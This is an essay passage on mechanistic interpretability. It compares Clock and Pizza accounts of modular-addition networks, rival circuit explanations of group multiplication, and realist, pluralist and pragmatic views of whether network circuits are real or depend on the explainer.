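In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. In each network, they examined the inputs to a group of neurons that shared a frequency. If attention had already added the angles, as in the textbook Clock algorithm, these inputs would have formed a circle with one point for each answer. In the Pizza algorithm, the averages fill a disc. The inputs formed a disc in both networks, and two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in each.

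To explain this result, the researchers treated a neuron's input as the sum of two waves, one for each number:

neuron's input = cos(*A* + φ₁) + cos(*B* + φ₂)

If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the group responds only to the sum of the two points, which traces out the Pizza disc. If they vary independently, the group keeps all four coordinates, cos *A*, sin *A*, cos *B* and sin *B*, and its activity forms a torus. Under these assumptions, the textbook Clock circle cannot occur.

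The researchers also repeated Zhong and colleagues' measurements on many more networks and found that neither gradient symmetry nor distance irrelevance always separated networks with fixed attention from those with ordinary attention. They concluded that the two designs are very close on every measure, but their gradient symmetry results are hard to reconcile with that. The statistical distance between the two designs was 0.78 on that measure, compared with 1.35 between a design that adds the inputs and one that keeps them separate. On distance irrelevance, the corresponding figures were 0.21 and 1.25.

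Ordinary attention does seem to have some effect, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons in networks that use it also responded to combinations of the two inputs. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity. The evidence now suggests that these networks mostly follow the Pizza algorithm, with some multiplication added, and that Zhong and colleagues treated a difference in degree as a difference in kind.

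The design that keeps the inputs separate is a better candidate for a different algorithm, because its neurons form a torus. On a 12-hour clock, the averages for 3 + 9 and 4 + 10 are both at the centre of the disc, but the two pairs are at different points on the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count the disc and the torus as one family, because adding coordinates turns a torus into a disc. By that standard, a network that kept only the first number would also belong to the family, although it couldn't add.

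### Rotations at different frequencies

Even networks that share an algorithm can use it at different frequencies. Schiffman trained three transformers from different seeds to add modulo 53. Each first memorised its training examples and then, after about 800 passes through them, abruptly began to get new sums right, a change called grokking. At that point, its core (the small set of directions that the task depends on) began to behave like a set of rotations, with each part turning by a fixed angle when the answer went up by one. The three networks differed in which frequencies they used and how many.

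The task guarantees some of this agreement. Adding one 53 times returns the original answer, so any linear rule that correctly describes "add one" has to repeat after 53 steps. A list with a separate entry for each of the 53 answers would pass this test too, and its rule would contain all 26 possible rotations. The number of dimensions is more informative, because the networks needed only about 15 when they first generalised and such a list would need 52.

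With further training, the networks moved closer to the list. Weight decay increased the cores from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of rotations approached 26. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after grokking, the number stayed low. Weight decay usually favours simpler networks, but it penalises the square of each weight, so spreading a signal over many weights incurs a smaller penalty than concentrating it. One rotation with a strength of 1 incurs a penalty of 1, whereas four rotations with a strength of 1/4 each give the same total with a penalty of 4 × 1/16, or 1/4.

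A researcher who counted each frequency as a separate subtask would therefore find a different number of subtasks depending on when training stopped, even though the network's answers stayed the same throughout. McCracken and colleagues' logarithmic count may likewise hold only for part of training.

### A similar dispute about shuffling

Modular addition is one of the simplest examples of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group. Researchers who trained networks to combine two shuffles disagreed about how the networks did it.

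Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks look up a matrix for each shuffle, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for every possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure is the Clock algorithm. In one network, the formula for this procedure explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits, and removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the product of the matrices ruined the network's performance. Each group has several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and networks trained from 50 seeds did not all use the same ones. Chughtai and colleagues called this "weak universality", because the networks' circuits belonged to the same family but were not all the same.

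Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found something that looked quite different. Suppose a neuron checks whether two shuffles together move the first card to position 5. Its inputs work as follows:

1. The first shuffle moves the card to some middle position, and the neuron receives a number for that position, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4.
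2. The second shuffle moves the card in one of the middle positions to position 5, and the neuron receives the negative of the number for that position.
3. If the two middle positions are the same, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays silent. If the neuron fires, the first card has certainly not ended up in position 5.

All shuffles that move the first card to the same middle position form a coset. For nearly every neuron, there was some kind of coset within which the neuron gave almost the same value for every shuffle. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple calculation of whether a shuffle is odd or even. In their account, these neurons miss half of the mismatches because they fire only when the total is positive. This explained why the networks' average error fell from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹³ when the researchers made the neurons respond to negative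 totals as well.

The two accounts are compatible. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the weights correspond to sets of points that the matrices rearrange. For shuffles of four cards, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron. Each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, as Chughtai and colleagues' account would suggest. The shuffles that move a given corner to the same place form a coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights have this structure exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions.

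Wu and colleagues also tested each account with programs that use it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. For 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, the programs based on the coset account never proved a minimum above 0 per cent. Those based on the combined account proved a minimum of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. They guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100, and many of those networks departed from the proposed structure. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is weak evidence against an account, since the fault may lie in how they turned it into a proof.

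Interventions had not settled the question. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before.

### Adding detail or removing it

Wu and colleagues tried to unify the two earlier accounts by adding detail that both had missed, which makes their account easier to prove wrong than either. McCracken and colleagues instead removed detail, so Clock and Pizza may count as the same only because the description is so abstract. Craver warned of this risk in classifying mechanisms into types.

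Some of their definitions increase this risk. An approximate coset is any run of neighbouring points on a circle, even one that covers the entire circle. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every neuron that follows a sine wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the theorem adds little to the observation that neurons follow sine waves. Their formula for the number of frequencies also assumes that a network's logits are sums of cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), which is the Clock formula and leaves out the factor that makes 3 + 9 hard for the Pizza algorithm.

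Still, the broad description rules some things out. A network that had memorised every sum would not need neurons that follow sine waves, and the task does not require the number of frequencies to grow with the logarithm of the modulus. These are discoveries about the networks, even if the name "approximate Chinese remainder algorithm" overstates them.

### Comparing predictions

We can choose between levels of description by asking which one predicts more about errors, interventions and new networks.

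| Question | Clock and Pizza formulas | Approximate Chinese remainder algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Which sums fail when only one circle is left? | Pizza: sums of nearly opposite numbers. Clock: no particular gap | Does not distinguish pairs with the same sum |
| What happens to 3 + 5 if the point entering the hidden layer is reversed? | Pizza: still 8. Clock: changes to 2 | No prediction |
| How many frequencies will a new network learn? | No prediction | Roughly the logarithm of the clock's size |
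| Which frequencies will it favour? | No prediction | Those that produce exact cosets, where these exist |

The finer description predicts errors better. The Pizza formula predicted that a weakened network would fail at particular gaps, and the network with fixed attention failed at those gaps. The reversal test would be useful because the two algorithms imply opposite results for the same network. Reversing the average changes nothing in the Pizza algorithm, since opposite directions have the same meaning. In the Clock algorithm, reversing the point at 240° moves it to 60°, so the answer becomes 2. If ordinary attention adds only a little multiplication, both networks should mostly keep their original answers after the reversal.

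Broader descriptions better predict how new networks behave. Schiffman treated the available frequencies as interchangeable and predicted that networks would grok sooner on larger moduli, which have more frequencies. Across networks trained from 12 seeds at each modulus, the delay between memorising and generalising closely followed the predicted curve, although Schiffman had to fit two constants to the data. The same reasoning would apply to both Clock and Pizza, so the difference between them is irrelevant to this prediction.

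Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why networks learn one representation for five-card shuffles much more often than another that uses matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues' account explains this by the number of neurons each representation needs, which is at least 25 for the common one and at least 100 for the rare one. Wu and colleagues already knew about the pattern when they explained it, so predicting which representations networks will learn for another mathematical group would be a stronger test.

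Researchers could test McCracken and colleagues' algorithm in a similar way. They could choose clock sizes that nobody has used, write down which frequencies each account predicts, and then train networks from many seeds. If the networks favoured exact cosets by the predicted amount, the broad description would capture something they share. If researchers could only fit it to the frequencies after training, the finer descriptions would provide all the explanation.

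## Realist, pluralist and pragmatic views of circuits

Circuits vary with the prompts, the settings and the search method, so it is tempting to conclude that the subtasks come from the explainer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers can find a circuit only relative to a task description and a choice of settings.
2. Even when they fix both, several incompatible circuits pass their tests.
3. Nothing else about the network favours one of these circuits over the others.
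4. Therefore the subtasks belong to the explainer, not to the network.

### Testing the argument

Premise 1 is true of nearly all circuit research, but it concerns how researchers find circuits. A surveyor has to choose a region and a scale before mapping a river, but neither choice affects where the river runs. Premise 1 also adds little to the argument, because premise 2 holds the task and settings fixed. Differences between tasks or settings can show that circuits are question-relative or method-relative, but the conclusion requires circuits to be indeterminate even when the task and settings are fixed.

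The best support for premise 2 comes from Méloux and colleagues, who found many circuits in every small network they could explain. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone that could perform the task. These circuits may be compatible, since some may differ only by a spare connection or be copies of one procedure. Their intervention tests provide stronger evidence. They found 159 ways to match two XOR algorithms to neurons in one network, with at least one match for each algorithm, and every match passed every swap of intermediate values. So premise 2 probably holds for tiny networks under current tests. The rival IOI circuits in GPT-2 small are weaker evidence, since they may all carry out the same steps.

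Premise 3 is the hardest to defend because it covers tests that nobody has run yet. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with the dispute between Chughtai's and Stander's teams about networks that combine two shuffles. Anyone who had applied premise 3 to that dispute would have been wrong, because later researchers found structure in the weights that both accounts had missed.

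A defender of premise 3 could reply that some disputes never end this way. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. But physicists can usually convert one formulation into the other, so the two may be a single theory in different notations. Méloux and colleagues also cite work suggesting that many questions about a network's mechanisms are computationally very hard. This difficulty might prevent researchers from ever finding the fact that would decide between two circuits, but it does not show that no such fact exists.

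The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. The surviving circuits might share some subtasks and differ on others, in which case the premises would show only that the network does not determine which circuit is right where they differ. To reach the conclusion, a critic would also have to show that the surviving circuits have no subtasks in common.

### Explanations inside the network

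Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a strong form of realism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. A network that does well on new data has developed internal structure by picking up regularities in its training data. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure.

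An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer. This standard is stricter than ordinary faithfulness, which compares only outputs. Two circuits that are equally faithful in the ordinary sense can therefore differ in how well they describe what the network does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt their main reason for believing in ur-explanations from Putnam, who argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They use this reasoning to argue that because networks make accurate predictions about new data, their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts a network's activity layer by layer, including under interventions, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

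This is a good reason not to dismiss a successful explanation as a fluke. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, and the argument supports that much less, because it would apply equally to two rival explanations if both predicted well. Success may also come from how an explanation was fitted, rather than from truth or luck. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible alignment maps made an algorithm fit an untrained network because the researchers had trained the maps to produce that fit.

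Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it. People start with different concepts, and someone who has to guarantee a system's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite "Dmitry's Koan", Vaintrob's principle that researchers can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that researchers have to choose how to measure precision.

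A realist can accept all this, since a coarse explanation and a detailed one can describe the same structure in the network. But a single ur-explanation, if one existed, would not determine which circuit to prefer at a given level of detail. The explanation that best matches the network's activity is a complete record of its calculations, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject as too long to be illuminating.

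They also propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, everything important for the behaviour of certain intelligent systems is understandable to humans, while the weak form claims this only for most of it. They offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing for it, and leave open which systems it covers. It would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a similar belief as the guiding idea of mechanistic interpretability, but notes that the field does not yet have an agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description.

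Optimism that humans can understand a network's circuits is separate from the view that its subtasks are natural. A network could divide its work into definite subtasks that no human could follow. If researchers then published only the circuits they understood, their selection would be biased, and the subtasks in those circuits would partly reflect the limits of human understanding.

### Methods from the life sciences

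If networks have natural parts, researchers need a way to find them. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) suggest that researchers study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Biologists break a behaviour into simpler functions, assign each function to a part, and sometimes rebuild the system from those parts to check their account. They repeat these steps with several kinds of evidence, because any one method can mislead.

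Kästner and Crook's main example is the curve-detecting circuit that Olah's team studied in the image network InceptionV1. It spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron, then traced the connections between neurons back to the input. They also used artificial images to rule out the rival hypothesis that the neurons detected a few particular curved objects instead of curves in general. The neurons responded to curves of any colour, whether or not the shapes were filled in. Finally, one researcher set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and its responses closely resembled the original's.

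Kästner and Crook consider this reconstruction a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. Whether it is severe depends on how easily other algorithms could have produced similar responses. Researchers could make the test more severe by building networks by hand to follow those algorithms and showing that their responses did not match.

Their position is only partly realist. They define a network's opacity as a lack of knowledge about the patterns that matter for a particular person's goals, so a network can be opaque to a regulator but not to its developer. They also treat decomposability as a matter of degree, and hold that researchers can establish it only by trying to decompose each network. They are not very worried about alien concepts, because scientists often invent or borrow concepts. Olah's team, for instance, took the idea of recurring "motifs" in a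 network from systems biology.

### What all valid circuits share

A more cautious realist could accept that several circuits are valid and believe only in what they share. This resembles structural realism in the philosophy of science. Worrall pointed out that scientists who replace a theory often abandon the things it posited but keep much of its mathematical structure. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, defines structural realism as the view that structures exist in nature and scientists discover them. The opposing view, structural idealism, is that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it.

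This position is appealing because a feature found in every valid circuit cannot be a product of choosing one circuit over another. It also fits findings that circuits from different searches can share a few connections even when most differ, and that networks with different attention heads can carry similar information.

But a realist who believes only in the parts that the circuits share can end up rejecting real parts. In the device with two switches, either of which can turn on the output, the two sufficient circuits have no switch in common, so this realist would have to deny that the device has switches. It would be better to believe what every adequate account predicts about interventions, such as what happens when someone turns on one switch by hand.

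The overlap also depends on which circuits count as valid, since admitting one strange circuit can remove a part from the overlap. Some features, such as information about which name was repeated in IOI, may be common to all circuits only because the task requires them.

### More than one right decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether researchers should look for a single correct decomposition. In their view, the metaphor of carving a network at its joints rests on the unexamined assumption that every network has one natural decomposition, regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

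When researchers change the settings of a sparse autoencoder, it may split one feature into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues argue that this "feature splitting" looks like a failure only to someone who expects a single correct set of features. Biologists routinely work with mechanisms inside other mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing is a single step in an account of a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

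Nested levels do little to undermine realism, though, because a network could have natural divisions at every level. Decompositions that cut across each other are a better test. A deck of cards divides into four suits or thirteen ranks, and neither division is a finer version of the other. Both are real, and which one matters depends on the game. If circuits for different tasks cut across each other like this, pluralism would be right, but the explainer would still not have invented the subtasks. Pluralism conflicts with realism only if two such decompositions answer the same question and neither answers it better.

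Some of Williams and colleagues' own advice could reduce the number of decompositions. They want researchers to pay more attention to unusual inputs and patterns of failure, which can distinguish between algorithms that normally give the same outputs. The sums that the Pizza algorithm gets wrong are an example.

### Prediction and control

For a pragmatist, it may not matter whether an explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues describe pragmatism as the view that explanations need only serve practical goals, such as predicting or controlling a network. Their example is a dispute about distributed alignment search, the standard way to fit an alignment map. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues objected that the method's interventions can activate dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation may misrepresent how the network works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that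 the explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think that being clear about the explanation's goal resolves the dispute.

The pragmatic view resolves the dispute only if prediction and control are all that anyone wants, and a method can achieve one without the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a recent turn towards "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers work to improve measurable results instead of trying to explain the network. It also warns that accurate predictions alone do not show that there is a mechanism anyone can manipulate. For example, a researcher might predict a model's errors from a signal that has no influence on them.

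Pragmatists face a harder problem when a network receives inputs unlike those in the tests. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, an image model that people could fool by sticking a written label on an object, such as the word "phone" on an apple. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, but researchers could explain it once they found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words. A pragmatist can value this knowledge for its usefulness, but it was useful because those neurons affected what the model did. So pragmatists have a reason to care whether a circuit describes the network, at least when they expect the network to receive unfamiliar inputs.

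### Decomposing the weights by simplicity

If several circuits predict equally well, perhaps researchers should choose the simplest. A group of recent methods applies this idea to a network's weights, following the principle of minimum description length, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that it "fails to carve the network at its joints". Their method writes the full list of weights, θ, as a sum of components:

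θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*_C

Braun and colleagues' method adjusts the components so that they add up to the network's original weights, the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input, and each is as simple as possible. They measure simplicity by rank, roughly the number of separate directions that a component reads from and writes to. In three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, the method recovered those mechanisms with small errors. Its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), states outright that components with these properties "comprise the network's mechanisms".

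In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into rank-one pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The model used about 10,000 of these pieces, but only 205 on average at any one position in a text.

This work weakens premise 1, because the method decomposes the network across its general training text without a task description. Its test is also stricter than that of most circuit searches. For each input, the method predicts which pieces the network needs. The output should then stay the same when the researchers partly or completely remove any combination of the other pieces, and an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues explain the need for this test by imagining a decomposition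 with a separate component for every input. Each component gives the right output for its own input, so together they reproduce the network perfectly, but they are only a lookup table. This decomposition would fail the stricter test, because leaving in the components for other inputs would interfere with the answer.

The real decomposition only partly passes this test. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83, where 0 means no difference. After 320 steps, it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an optimiser can always exploit faint noise in parts that barely matter. They suggest setting the required level by asking which removals researchers are likely to make in practice, which makes the standard depend on the explainer's purposes.

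The measure of simplicity also needed adjusting. Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when their input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Measured by rank, each of these pieces was as simple as possible. The researchers therefore added a penalty for pieces that the network uses often, which makes the method more likely to separate such jobs. This was sensible, but it relied on their own judgement of what counts as one job. Grouping the pieces into larger mechanisms requires another setting, which balances the number of groups against their complexity, and they did not tune it carefully. They say that they have no principled, general measure of simplicity, and that accepting "ground truth" mechanisms in realistic networks is a philosophical step.

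### Whether simplicity depends on the language

A general measure might not remove the explainer's choices, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The table illustrates this with the number of gates that each of the two XOR procedures needs in two languages.

| Gates available | Using "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*" | Using "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*" |
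|---|---|---|
| and, or, not | 4 | 5 |
| or, without | 4 | 3 |

The first procedure is simpler in the language with "and", "or" and "not", but the second is simpler in the language with "or" and "without", because "*a* and *b*" has to be written there as "*a* without (*a* without *b*)". Nothing about XOR is a reason to prefer one language over the other.

Information theory offers a partial remedy. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant *c* such that the lengths of the shortest programs for any given output differ by at most *c*, because a programmer can always add a translator of fixed length. If one explanation is shorter than another by more than 2*c* in one language, it is also shorter in the other. But translators can be long, and a difference of one gate or a few connections is far too small for this guarantee to apply.

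In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the length of an explanation relative to a background theory. They also distinguish it from the number of things that the explanation posits and from the length of the shortest program that generates it, and note that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. As another way to choose, they suggest preferring explanations that are hard to vary. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers

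log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*.

This would count against a circuit with unnecessary connections, since removing one would improve the score. But two very different circuits can both be hard to vary, because each can score higher than any slight variation of itself. The formula also still needs a measure of complexity.

A realist's best reply is to describe circuits using only the network's own operations. Bushnaq and colleagues note that every combination of their components is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. Other methods replace parts of the network with differently built ones, which may compute things in ways the original could not. Restricting descriptions to the network's own operations excludes many contrived ones. It does not determine how to weigh the number of pieces against how often the network uses them, so simplicity can rule out bad circuits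 more reliably than it can choose between good ones.

### When a second analyst disagrees

An auditor might have to approve a language model partly on the basis of a circuit. A second analyst could realistically submit a different circuit, since Mahale found that pairs of specifications for IOI usually led to different claims.

For a realist, at least one of the filings is wrong or incomplete, unless they describe the network at different levels of detail. The auditor should not rely on either until the analysts have run an intervention for which the two circuits predict different results. Even if the filings agreed, that would not be enough to rely on them if both analysts had used the same prompts and the same kind of ablation.

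An auditor who believed only in invariants could ask the analysts to run many searches and record only the findings that recur. For IOI, they might record that the position of the repeated name controls the answer, without listing any heads. Another analyst would be more likely to confirm such a claim. However, it would do little to help check whether a developer had removed a dangerous ability, because a spare path found in only some searches could restore it.

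If analysts reported different circuits, pluralists would first check whether the analysts had asked the same question. They would want each analyst to state the task description, settings and level of detail used, and they would treat two circuits as conflicting only if the analysts could not translate one into the other.

The pragmatic solution is to compare the analysts' predictions instead of their circuits. Before the tests, each analyst would write down which prompts the model will get wrong and what will happen when particular components are ablated. The other analyst would then run the tests. Both analysts could pass even if they had proposed different circuits. The approval would cover only conditions similar to those tested, so if a company switched from drafting letters with the model to screening loan applications, the auditor would need new predictions.
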